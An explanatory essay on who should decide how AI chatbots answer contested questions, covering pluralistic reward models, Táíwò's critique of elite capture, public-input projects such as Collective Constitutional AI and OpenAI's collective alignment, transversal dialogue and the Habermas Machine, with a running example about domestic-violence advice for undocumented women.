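Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. An online forum either removes a post or leaves it up, even if every member has a personal reward model. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a pipeline for such cases that begins with individuals and ends with a vote:

1. The developer learns shared components and a set of weights for each participant.
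2. The AI writes several possible replies. A jury of participants' reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As values change over time, the developer collects a few comparisons from new participants, fits their weights to the same components and adds their models to the pool of jurors.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, using six moral components, including care, loyalty and purity. Models fitted to 20 comparisons per person ordered pairs of replies correctly 86 to 91 percent of the time. The individual models were fairly accurate, but the outcome still depended on who sat on the jury and how it voted.

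A mixed jury gave each of the three centuries a third of the seats, which was itself a decision about how to weight them. On questions about gender equality and marriage, the sixteenth-century jury's favorite reply won most often under the rules that picked the reply with the most first choices or eliminated the weakest replies in rounds. Under the Borda and Copeland rules, the twentieth-century jury's favorite usually won. All four rules gave the same result only on a question about witchcraft.

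Because Freedman invented the jurors' values, the experiment can't predict how a real jury would vote. The study by Eldagla and colleagues, who include Freedman, found no reliable personal signal in two real datasets, so jurors built from current data might resemble one another more than the people they represent do. The pipeline still has an advantage over a single reward model, because anyone with access to the rankings can see how each juror voted and what a different rule would have chosen.

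### Which requests tailoring can settle

Whether tailoring removes the need for a collective choice depends mainly on who has to live with the reply.

| Request | What the company can leave to the user | What it has to settle for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of a reply | Warmth, length and formality | Very little |
| A weekly meal plan | Taste, budget and religious rules | Which foods are unsafe with an allergy |
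| Whether to move to another city | How to weigh family against career | Facts about jobs and rents |
| Which applicant to hire | How to present the comparison | Which criteria are fair to the applicants |
| An account of a war | Reading level and amount of detail | What happened, and whose suffering to include |

In the first three cases, different users can get different replies without wronging anyone, and asking a panel how warm the chatbot should be would waste effort. Hiring is different because the applicants aren't the users. A manager who values loyalty may want the chatbot to prefer people who resemble the current staff, and a better profile of the manager would only make the advice more unfair.

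Tailoring an account of a war to each reader can harm people indirectly. If readers on each side get a version that leaves out the other side's dead, each may be satisfied, but they will find it harder to discuss a settlement. The company that makes the AI could give both sides the same facts and explain where their interpretations differ, but it would still have to decide which facts and interpretations to include.

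Some requests are hard to classify as private or not. A plan to move, for example, isn't private if the user has children. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that about a quarter of the requests for personal advice in a sample of real chatbot conversations involved a conflict between values. Their method tailors answers only for requests that raise questions of value, but it uses the same classifier for everyone to identify those requests.

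The woman with the violent husband needs both kinds of answer. She decides how much risk to take and whether to leave, and a chatbot that knows her well can help her think those decisions through. But what the local police do with callers' details doesn't depend on her values. Her chatbot can warn her on the first day she uses it only if the company has already learned about the danger from someone else.

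## Who speaks for a group in AI consultations

A company that wants to learn what happens to undocumented women who call the police has to find someone to ask. Suppose one of its engineers was once undocumented. She arrived as a child, won a scholarship, became a citizen and now earns a good salary. Her colleagues agree in advance to accept her answer about what the chatbot should say. She may well know more than they do. But she has never called the police about a husband, and the education that got her the job sets her apart from most of the women who need the advice.

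### Táíwò's argument against deference

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes a similar offer. Helen, a freelance journalist, wanted to give him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighborhood Helen had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

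Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory. He objects to a common way of applying them, which he calls deference: giving the floor, and often the last word, to whoever in the room belongs to the affected group. His argument has five steps:

1. People in some rooms, such as newsrooms and conference rooms, have power over people outside them.
2. Getting into these rooms is an advantage, and it usually takes earlier advantages to get in.
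3. The members of an oppressed group who get in therefore tend to differ from the rest of the group.
4. Deference treats them as if they could speak for everyone in it.
5. It therefore helps the group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources, which Táíwò calls elite capture.

He uses his own family as an example. After 1965, American immigration law favored skilled workers like his parents, and their advantages helped him get into advanced classes and then university. About 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day.

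In his 2022 book, *Elite Capture*, Táíwò expands the argument and treats capture as something unequal systems tend to produce, even without conspiracy or bad faith.

How much the third step matters depends on the topic. The photographs in *Gender Shades* showed members of parliament, and the software still misclassified many of the darker-skinned women despite their high status. A Black woman in parliament could report that error as well as a Black woman who cleans the building. Advice about calling the police is different, because money, legal status and access to a lawyer all affect what happens after the call.

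Táíwò also doubts that suffering teaches people much by itself. He thinks it can damage people as easily as it strengthens them, and that gaining insight from it takes deliberate work. Deference leaves that work to a few people and lets everyone else avoid responsibility. If the engineer's answer turns out to be dangerous, for example, her colleagues can excuse themselves by saying they listened to her.

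He proposes building new rooms instead, and his main example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. A month after the city changed its water source in April 2014, residents reported that their water was discolored and smelled bad. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later left two contaminated samples out of a report on lead. Residents joined with scientists who had laboratories, gave their neighbors sampling kits and exposed the report as fraudulent. By 2020 the state was agreeing to pay affected families $600 million. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was African American, like many of the residents, but that did not make him their representative.

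A chatbot company could follow this example by paying an immigrant women's organization and a legal clinic to record what happens when their clients call the police in different cities. The engineer could help set that up, much as Táíwò answered Helen by suggesting they write something together.

### What defenders of deference can reply

Defenders of deference can say that Táíwò compares it with an ideal that is rarely available. He concedes that deference is often better than what came before it, and that the person in the room may know more than anyone else there. A company that must publish its rules next month can't build a new institution first. Táíwò answers that who gets into the room is the last thing anyone should treat as fixed. The company could reasonably take the engineer's advice this month, provided it doesn't use her answer as a reason to stop looking for other people to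 consult.

Another reply comes from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who argued in 1999 that disadvantaged groups have good reason to want representatives who share their background when they distrust outsiders, or when an issue is too new for anyone to have taken a position on it. Many questions about chatbots are new in this way. One of Mansbridge's examples is Carol Moseley Braun, who in 1993 was the only Black member of the US Senate and persuaded it to reverse itself and refuse to renew a patent on an emblem that included a Confederate flag. A senator is an elite member of any group, yet she saw a problem that most of her colleagues had missed.

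Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, describe something similar from inside AI research. As students, they took a data science course in which an assignment told them to delete unusual patients from a set of medical records. They realized the deleted patients included people like them, but a program graded the work, so they could not contest the instruction, and they put their concern aside. The three are now graduate students at private American universities, so they are both marginalized and well placed. Their account illustrates how someone's position can help her notice a problem she has no power to fix, but it is based on 16 hours of their own discussions and can't show how common such experiences are.

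These replies give stronger support for asking better-placed members of a group to raise problems than for letting them settle the answer. The engineer needs to know of only one case to warn the company about deportation, but she needs to know what many other women think before she can tell it that undocumented women would accept a certain risk.

### Capture within a group and capture by the company

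Elite capture in Táíwò's sense happens within a group. In a consultation, it begins with recruitment, which favors people with free time, a good internet connection, fluent English and no fear of giving their names. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, point out that a highly paid technology worker and an insecurely employed content moderator in the same country can have very different experiences of AI. They want to give more say to people exposed to harm, whatever category they belong to.

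A company can also control the outcome of a consultation, whoever takes part, because it usually commissions the work, chooses the questions, edits the answers and decides which to adopt. One can tell the two problems apart by imagining every participant replaced with a more typical member of the same group. If the result would improve, better-placed members had too much influence. If the questions would still give participants no chance to mention immigration enforcement, the problem lies with the company.

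The two can also reinforce each other. A company will find it easier to work with spokespeople who know its vocabulary and don't challenge its plans, and these spokespeople are likely to be among the group's better-placed members.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that develops ways for the public to shape technology, asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) how 1,002 people used Polis, a website where participants propose statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

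Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the organizers considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. That would have been a clear case of what Táíwò warns about, since people who work in AI would have stood in for everyone of their race or sex. Instead, the organizers had a survey company recruit a sample that matched American adults on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, because the company's tools did not allow it.

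Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In a pilot without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it. The filter could have excluded many people who would be affected by chatbots but did not follow the news about them.

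The organizers also shaped the material. They wrote 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the submissions. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training could not meet, leaving 275. The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model.

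To choose among the statements, Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement received a score:

score = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each. This protects a minority large enough to form its own opinion group, but does much less for a small group whose members are spread across both opinion groups.

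Suppose someone had proposed that the chatbot mention the risk of deportation before advising people to contact the police. Suppose also that undocumented people made up 3 percent of each opinion group and all agreed, while 60 percent of the others agreed and the rest clicked "unsure". Support would be 61 percent in each group, and the proposal would score 0.37, far too low, even though nobody had voted against it.

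About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The team trained a model on each constitution. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models performed equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The public constitution left out statements that divided the two opinion groups, such as opposing statements about whether the common good or individual rights should come first.

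Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group because they wanted to protect participants' privacy and avoid claiming that a few people spoke for everyone like them. Táíwò would probably sympathize with the second reason. But without a breakdown, their analysis doesn't show which groups lost most often.

### OpenAI's public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's consultation reached more countries but gave participants less control over the questions. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four replies to each and gave reasons. They did not read the Model Spec.

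A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The average can also hide a small group's objections.

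Researchers and a language model separately looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the gaps, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company changed its guidance on political content. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica and to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

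OpenAI had sensible reasons for caution. Participants had judged each reply on its own, without considering children's safety or the danger of large-scale political manipulation. But the company could have told them about these concerns and asked again. It acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with them, so they had no chance to correct any misreading of their views.

A January 2026 follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), recorded more of people's reasons. It contains about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 prompts, based on answers from the 2025 participants. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. They never saw each other's additions, so a woman who wrote "warn her about deportation" could not have found out whether anyone agreed.

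Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full set, one criterion was that the chatbot should point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context. The shorter version requires only that the chatbot mention how polygyny affects gender equality, and leaves out the religious context. Women in polygynous households in rural Senegal were also unlikely to have taken part, since participants had to read English and Senegal's official language is French.

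In a later test with 982 people, participants preferred the reply that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. The test included 297 new participants from 31 countries, so the criteria predicted more than the tastes of the people who wrote them. The test could not show what people outside the sample would have added to the criteria.

Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that people should be able to trace an automated summary back to what participants said and to contest it. OpenAI made tracing possible by publishing the full set. Contesting the summary would require a procedure for participants to object and get an answer.

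### Research workshops and a community-led project

Smaller projects can let participants question more of the design. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) held four workshops on language models as research assistants. For two weeks before the workshops, 12 participants kept diaries of replies that seemed wrong for the situation. They then spent about three hours discussing which values were at stake and designing ways to respond. One of these was deliberately not using the model, an option that people don't have in a survey that asks them to rank four replies.

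The researchers recruited participants through their own academic networks and looked for variety in discipline and experience with language models. That made sense for a study of research assistants. If a company used the same method to learn about domestic violence, it would hear mainly from people with university contacts and time to take part.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further by running its own project. It wanted software to transcribe its archive of Māori-language recordings. In 2018 it asked speakers to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the new recordings to build speech recognition and kept control of the data, which it licenses only for purposes that benefit Māori.

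Because a Māori organization chose the goal and kept the data, no outside company could overrule it. Elite capture within the group was still possible, because fluent speakers could contribute recordings more easily than Māori who had never had the chance to learn the language, and the broadcaster's leaders decide which uses count as beneficial. Transcription usually has a right answer, so the project had fewer disputes to settle than one about a chatbot's advice would.

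### What random selection can and can't do

Choosing participants by lottery removes the need for anyone to pick a spokesperson. If everyone accepts the invitation, an undocumented farm worker is as likely to take part as an engineer. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. This independence would reduce the risk of a company capturing the assembly.

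Small groups can easily drop out of a random sample. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that a sample of *n* people includes none of its members is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a group that is 0.1 percent of the population:

| People in sample | Expected members | Chance of none | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.1 | 86% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 80% |
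| 10,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% | more than 99% |

One member can't show the range of views within the group. To have a 95 percent chance of hearing an opinion that a fifth of the group holds, the company would need to consult 14 members, which would take a random sample of about 14,000 people.

Some people also refuse invitations to join a panel. Suppose undocumented women with violent partners were 1 percent of a city's adults but accepted invitations a tenth as often as everyone else. A panel of 1,000 would include about one of them instead of ten, and would have about a 36 percent chance of including none. The women who accepted would probably be those with the least to fear.

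A random sample is still useful for questions that affect everyone, such as how cautious a chatbot should be by default. To learn about dangers that only a small group knows about, the company has to seek out that group.

### Quotas, organizations, rotation and payment

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
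| Quotas | Guarantee that a group is present | Which members fill the seats |
| Community organizations | Bring shared analysis and the trust of members | Whether leaders reflect the membership |
| Rotating delegates | Stop one person from becoming the permanent voice | Newcomers know less than the company's staff |
| Payment | Lets people take part who can't afford unpaid time | Fear, language and dependence on whoever pays |

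Quotas can reproduce elite capture within the groups they cover. Suppose a company reserves ten seats for undocumented immigrants, 10 percent of whom have a degree. If graduates are five times as likely to volunteer, they will fill about 36 percent of the seats. The company could add a quota for education, but every extra attribute multiplies the combinations it has to fill. A lottery among everyone willing to serve would not help, because the volunteers include too many graduates. The company would have to make it easier for people without degrees to volunteer by holding meetings in the evening, providing interpreters and paying for childcare.

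Because payment records could identify undocumented women, a shelter might have to pay them on the company's behalf. The shelter would then have some power over who takes part, and it might avoid criticizing a company that funds it. Paying through an independent foundation would reduce the pressure not to criticize.

Organizations can take a draft rule back to their members and report what they say, which individual delegates can't do. Before relying on an organization, a company should find out how it chooses its leaders, whether members can remove them and who pays for its work. The company should also consult more than one, since the easiest to find may be the one with the best-connected staff. When delegates rotate, staggered terms would let experienced delegates teach new ones, so that the company's employees aren't the only people who remember earlier decisions.

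A company could combine these measures for its advice on domestic violence. Several shelters and immigrant organizations could each invite women to volunteer, choose among the volunteers by lottery, and arrange interpreters and payment. The women could add their own questions before the company settled the agenda.

The company could still ignore what participants say. It could let them decide, but it remains legally responsible for its chatbot, and a panel might overlook risks to people who aren't on it. It could at least publish the proposals as participants worded them, explain in writing why it rejected any, and let participants reply before the rule takes effect.

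Another option is for someone other than the AI companies to run the consultation. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in July 2026, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become central to international AI governance. The companies would then no longer set the agenda, but a public body can also protect itself at the expense of the people it serves, as Michigan's environmental agency did in Flint.

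## Dialogue and coalition instead of aggregation

A company that surveys people treats their opinions as fixed and combines them itself. But two women who disagree about calling the police might both change their advice after each hears what happened when the other called. Feminists working across the front lines of national conflicts built what they called transversal politics around that possibility. It is a form of dialogue in which participants stay rooted in their own position while trying to imagine themselves in other people's positions.

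### Rooting and shifting

In the mid-1990s, a group of feminists from Bologna, Italy, began traveling to countries at war to support women there. They used *politica trasversale* to describe both their own border crossings and the cooperation they saw between women on opposing sides. In *Transversal Politics*, the researcher Cynthia Cockburn credits the sociologist Nira Yuval-Davis with bringing the term into English.

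Yuval-Davis (2000), in *Multi-layered Citizenship and the Boundaries of the 'Nation-State'*, uses "rooting" to mean that participants acknowledge their own position. "Shifting" means trying to understand how other people's positions shape the way they see the world. An undocumented woman roots when she explains that she distrusts the police because officers handed her cousin to immigration authorities. She shifts when she asks what she would want from the chatbot if she were a citizen whose husband had a gun. She can do this without having to abandon her own view, which Cockburn and Hunter (1999), in *Transversal politics and translating practices*, call "shifting without tearing up your roots".

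Religious fundamentalists also emphasize difference, but Yuval-Davis objects that they replace equality with it. Participants in a transversal dialogue respect one another from the start and acknowledge that some of them have more money, legal protection or political influence than others.

Yuval-Davis argues that what people say, rather than who they are, should set the limits of a dialogue. *Power, Intersectionality and the Politics of Belonging* (Yuval-Davis, 2011) adds that participants act as advocates and not as representatives of a group. A citizen who has worked in a shelter for years could therefore argue for undocumented women's safety, and an undocumented woman would not win an argument just by being undocumented. This makes elite capture less of a threat, because nobody claims to speak for their whole group. The company would still need people who know what happens after a call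 to the police, and the citizen may not know this.

The dialogue also has limits. Yuval-Davis's example is Southall Black Sisters, a London organization that defends women of every ethnic and religious community against domestic violence and rejects cultural excuses for it. The group opposes people who want to solve the problem by deporting violent migrant men, since men of all classes and communities commit domestic violence but only migrants face deportation for it. These people also want to stop the violence, but they don't share the anti-racist values that Southall Black Sisters requires of an ally.

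### Three alliances in places at war

Cockburn, in *The Space Between Us*, studied three women's organizations to see what such cooperation involves in practice. The Women's Support Network in Belfast linked women's centers in Catholic and Protestant districts. Medica, in central Bosnia, treated women refugees, many of whom had been raped by soldiers. Most of its staff were Bosnian Muslims, but about a tenth came from Serb, Croat or other backgrounds. Bat Shalom brought together Jewish and Palestinian citizens of northern Israel to campaign for peace.

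In Belfast, Cockburn noticed that the women acknowledged their differences but didn't assume they knew what a label meant. A "Protestant" might be a churchgoer, or a secular woman who felt stuck with the name. The women also brought up other differences, such as those affecting Chinese and African migrants, so that they didn't focus only on the conflict between the two sides. They admitted the wrongs done to each side without blaming everyone on the other side. They developed careful ways of running meetings and limited their agenda to what they could currently agree on.

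In 1998 the three organizations exchanged visits, usually sending four women for two weeks. Cockburn (1999) reports in *Crossing borders* that the visits brought out problems the groups had learned to avoid. Gillian Gibson, a Protestant member of the Belfast network, had at first kept her opinions to herself because she thought its culture was Catholic and Republican. She asked whether Serb and Croat staff at Medica, which rarely discussed ethnicity, might feel silenced too, and one of the Bosnian women agreed that they might.

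Goodwill between the women did not remove their fear. When the Belfast network held a party for its Israeli visitors in a pub known as Republican, mostly women from Catholic areas came. The Palestinian visitors were surprised that friends would not go to the pub together. But on a later evening, an unknown car followed a Protestant colleague home from a pub in a Catholic village.

The Belfast and Bosnian women had met funders who wanted fixed numbers of participants from each side. They found this artificial, because it encouraged people to meet in order to fill in a form. Cockburn realized that she had done the same by asking for two Catholics and two Protestants. A company that fills a panel by quota could similarly push participants into speaking as representatives of their category.

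These are studies of alliances that had already survived, by a researcher who admired them. They show a lot about what it takes to hold an alliance together, but not how often attempts fail. Cockburn thinks the exchanges worked because all three groups had long practice with difficult alliances, and that less experienced groups might have done worse. A company that brings strangers together for a weekend can't expect the same result.

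### Coalitions between groups and inside them

The discomfort would not have surprised the American singer and activist Bernice Johnson Reagon. She gave a speech on coalition politics at a women's music festival in 1981. Two years later it appeared in *Home Girls*, a Black feminist anthology, according to *Antagonisms between bourgeois and coalitional formations*. Washington Monthly's *It's Time to Leave Home* (2015) quotes her warning that there was "nowhere you can go and only be with people who are like you".

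Reagon contrasted a coalition with a home. People go home for comfort, but they join a coalition because they need others whom they may neither like nor trust. She thought that people who judge a coalition by how good it feels have confused it with a home. By her standard, a consultation that every participant enjoyed may have avoided the subject that divided them. Discomfort doesn't prove that a consultation succeeded, though, and taking part is riskier for some people than for others. An undocumented woman may risk arrest by attending, which a citizen would not.

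Crenshaw wrote that identity groups are themselves "in fact coalitions, or at least potential coalitions waiting to be formed". Race, for instance, can be a coalition of men and women of color, or of straight and gay people of color. She hoped that seeing groups this way would make it easier for members to challenge a group that feels like home when it ignores part of who they are. On her account, undocumented women who disagree are still a real group and can act together, but they have to negotiate what they will ask for.

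### Why a dialogue doesn't need a complete list

A weighted vote needs a list of groups before counting can start, whereas a dialogue can begin with whoever has a stake in the question and is willing to listen, provided the participants can change the agreement when someone new joins. Yuval-Davis uses Collins's phrase "unfinished knowledge" to describe what each position contributes. If every contribution is partial, it is normal for the set of participants to be incomplete, and the company can start without fixing that first.

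Yuval-Davis thinks the social divisions to consider vary with time and place, and she doesn't fix how many there are. She thinks choosing them involves both facts and political struggle. Her view resembles the regulative ideal, which also replaces a finished list with a duty to keep looking. A dialogue has no votes, so a group can't gain any by splitting in two, though it can still dominate the conversation by sending more speakers.

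The method depends heavily on how well people can shift. Cockburn writes that standing in another person's shoes has never been a real possibility, and that participants have to rely on imagination. Imagination can help a citizen take deportation seriously once someone has mentioned it, but she is much less likely to realize through imagination alone that another woman's visa depends on her marriage. If no participant knows about that danger, the agreement will not address it, however generous everyone is. The right to reopen the agreement is therefore essential to the method.

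### Power, refusal and cost

Shifting is harder for some people than for others. In Israel, Cockburn found that nearly all Palestinian citizens except the oldest spoke Hebrew, while very few Jewish citizens had learned Arabic. The less powerful side had already made much of the effort to understand the other. In a company's consultation, undocumented women would probably have to explain themselves in English to people who had never needed Spanish. For this reason, Cockburn and Hunter reject the search for a single common language and want participants to learn one another's languages. Interpreters would help, but Cockburn's project could not afford them throughout each visit.

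An equal conversation also doesn't give participants power over people outside it. Yuval-Davis points out that Southall Black Sisters can't stop the deportations it opposes. She wants participants to confront powerful people who don't share their values, and to resist them if persuasion fails. A company that hosts a dialogue can ignore the result, as it can with any consultation.

Yuval-Davis accepts that some aims can't be reconciled. A person who wants the chatbot to help deport undocumented immigrants and one who wants it to protect them from deportation may understand each other fully and still disagree. The Belfast women could often leave such matters off the agenda, but a company can't always do so, because its rule may have to cover the matter that divides people.

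Critics can also object that requiring shared values decides the outcome in advance. Political movements may choose their allies, but a chatbot also serves people who favor strict immigration enforcement. If the company admits only people who already oppose deportation, their agreement will be weak evidence of what the wider public could accept. But if it admits everyone, some participants may use the meetings to intimidate others. A narrower entry condition seems fairer, and the company could require everyone to accept only that no user should have to live with violence and that participants must listen to one another, leaving immigration policy open.

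Some people will refuse to shift, and may have good reasons. Nobody should require a woman who has escaped a violent husband to imagine his point of view. Yuval-Davis separates defending people's rights from accepting them as allies, so people who stay out of the dialogue, or whose values the participants reject, still deserve protection. By the same reasoning, a company that makes a chatbot must consider what happens to people who never joined the dialogue.

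Time sets another limit. If each of *n* participants spends ten minutes trying to see the question from every other participant's position, the total is:

10 × *n* × (*n* − 1) minutes

Three people need one hour, 12 people need 22 hours, and 40 people need 260 hours. Splitting people into small groups saves time, but somebody then has to combine the groups' conclusions. Cockburn found that even four travelers had trouble conveying what they had learned to colleagues at home. A company could realistically use this method for a few serious disputes, but not for every rule.

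### Three women and one rule

Suppose a company invites three women to work out how its chatbot should discuss domestic violence and the police.

Rosa was undocumented for years and now volunteers with an immigrant women's group. She wants the chatbot to mention the police only if the user does. Joan, whose sister was killed by her husband, wants it to recommend calling the police every time, without caveats. Denise, who is Black and runs a hotline, wants it to recommend a hotline first. Crenshaw found that women of color were often reluctant to call the police because officers were frequently hostile and home could be a refuge from racism. She added that the same wish for privacy kept some women from getting help.

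They begin by explaining where their views come from. Rosa describes a neighbor who called the police and ended up in deportation proceedings herself. Joan says her sister delayed calling because friends told her the police would make things worse. Denise has spoken to callers whom officers treated as suspects.

Each then describes the reply that would have helped someone in another woman's story. Rosa admits that a chatbot could have failed Joan's sister by never mentioning the police. Joan accepts that Rosa's neighbor needed to know the risk before calling. Denise concedes that a hotline with a waiting list is of little use to someone whose attacker is in the room.

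At one point Joan suggests telling frightened wives that a police report could get a violent immigrant husband deported. Rosa and Denise object that this would use immigration law to punish some violent men and not others, and Joan drops the idea. If she had insisted, the women might have had to either record that disagreement too or stop.

After several meetings, they have settled some points but not others. The company makes a provisional choice on the rest and writes this rule:

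| Subject | Status | Rule | Recorded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to violence | Agreed | Never tell a user to put up with violence or excuse it as a private or cultural matter. | None |
| Immigration | Agreed | Don't ask about legal status. Tell every user that in some places a police report can reach immigration authorities. | None |
| User's decision | Agreed | Explain the options and respect the user's choice. | None |
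| Immediate danger | Disputed | Give the emergency number first, then the immigration warning. | Rosa: a woman may call before she reads the warning. |
| No immediate danger | Disputed | Give a confidential hotline first and describe the police as an option. | Joan: the danger can become fatal before she gets help. |

The company adds that it will review the rule after six months, or sooner if any of the women reports that the advice caused harm. It also says that it made the two disputed choices itself, so that nobody mistakes them for a consensus.

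The three women agreed that every user should get the immigration warning, because asking about legal status could frighten away the people who most needed it. None of them had proposed this at the start, so a vote on their opening proposals could not have chosen it. But the dialogue is invented, and its author could make it end well. Three real women might leave angrier than they came, and even this agreement leaves the most urgent case in dispute.

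### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested whether AI can help larger numbers of people find common ground. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published the results in *Science*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach fair agreements by exchanging reasons as equals. It works in four steps:

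1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. Members criticize the winning statement in writing, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and covered subjects such as immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. They also rated the machine's statements clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly designed to reflect the British population.

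The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine outperforms a skilled mediator. More agreement isn't always better, since a group can agree on a mistake. The system didn't check facts, so if everyone in a group wrongly believed that police never share information with immigration authorities, it could have turned that belief into a well-written consensus statement.

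Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, raised two concerns when the results came out. A minority might be too small to influence a group's statement even if the outcome affected it most. Participants also had no chance to explain their feelings to one another and develop empathy. On the first point, Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. Including dissent helps a minority only if someone in the group holds its view and writes it down.

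The second concern marks the main difference from transversal politics. Participants wrote to a machine, which reconciled their views. They could root themselves by explaining where their opinions came from, but nothing required them to shift. Yuval-Davis had already distinguished her approach from Habermas's by its reliance on trust between people who share values. The machine also reintroduces aggregation, since it uses a voting rule to choose among drafts.

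The machine, however, can serve many groups at once, and it gives shy people as much room to write as confident ones. Participants can also correct a draft, which respondents to OpenAI's 2025 survey could not do with the company's final proposals.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since disagreed about what such tools are for. In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud supported using them to explore what people might agree on but warned against letting the tools make binding decisions.

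In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used AI in a public consultation about the area's next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 residents submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes through Polis, the website that Anthropic's 2023 project had used. An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit then helped sort and summarize the results. The consultation reached far more people than a series of meetings could have, and it found many ideas that most voters supported. But residents reacted to short, anonymous statements, so they could not ask one another to explain their reasons.

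Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs online forums, including some about AI agents, that involve more conversation. People from a broadly representative sample read briefing materials, question experts and talk in small video groups, where an automated moderator divides the speaking time. They answer the same survey before and after, so researchers can measure how their opinions changed. Unlike Bowling Green's voters, participants can hear the reasons behind an opinion, but they finish with separate survey answers instead of a text they negotiated together.

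Arzberger and colleagues' workshops on research assistants came closer to a transversal dialogue, but their participants did not have to cross a divide like the one between Rosa and Joan.

A company could combine these designs by using a system like the Habermas Machine to draft and a moderated conversation to explain. It would still have to add a lasting right to reopen the result, which none of these methods provides by itself.

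### Turning an agreement into training

Rosa, Joan and Denise can leave a question open, but the chatbot has to answer the next user. It can arrange the emergency number, the hotline and the immigration warning in six orders, and each reply must use one. The company can record Rosa's objection to the order it chose, but it can't also follow the order she preferred in the same reply.

Someone also has to choose the wording. "A police report can reach immigration authorities" may make the risk sound remote, while "calling the police could get you deported" may frighten a citizen with a foreign accent. A translator might use a word for "authorities" that makes the police and immigration officers sound like the same people.

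Then someone has to decide what counts as immediate danger. A woman might write that her husband is asleep but has promised to kill her when he wakes up. If most of the company's training examples describe a man who is already attacking, the chatbot may not treat this as immediate danger and may put the hotline first. All three women could have approved the written rule without noticing this problem.

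Before releasing the new version, the company can catch some of these mistakes by showing the women the trained chatbot's replies, including some to difficult cases. They may judge that a reply follows the words of their agreement but misses its purpose. They may also disagree about whether a reply follows the rule. If Joan and Denise think it does and Rosa thinks it doesn't, the company again has to decide how much each judgment counts, though it now knows why they differ.
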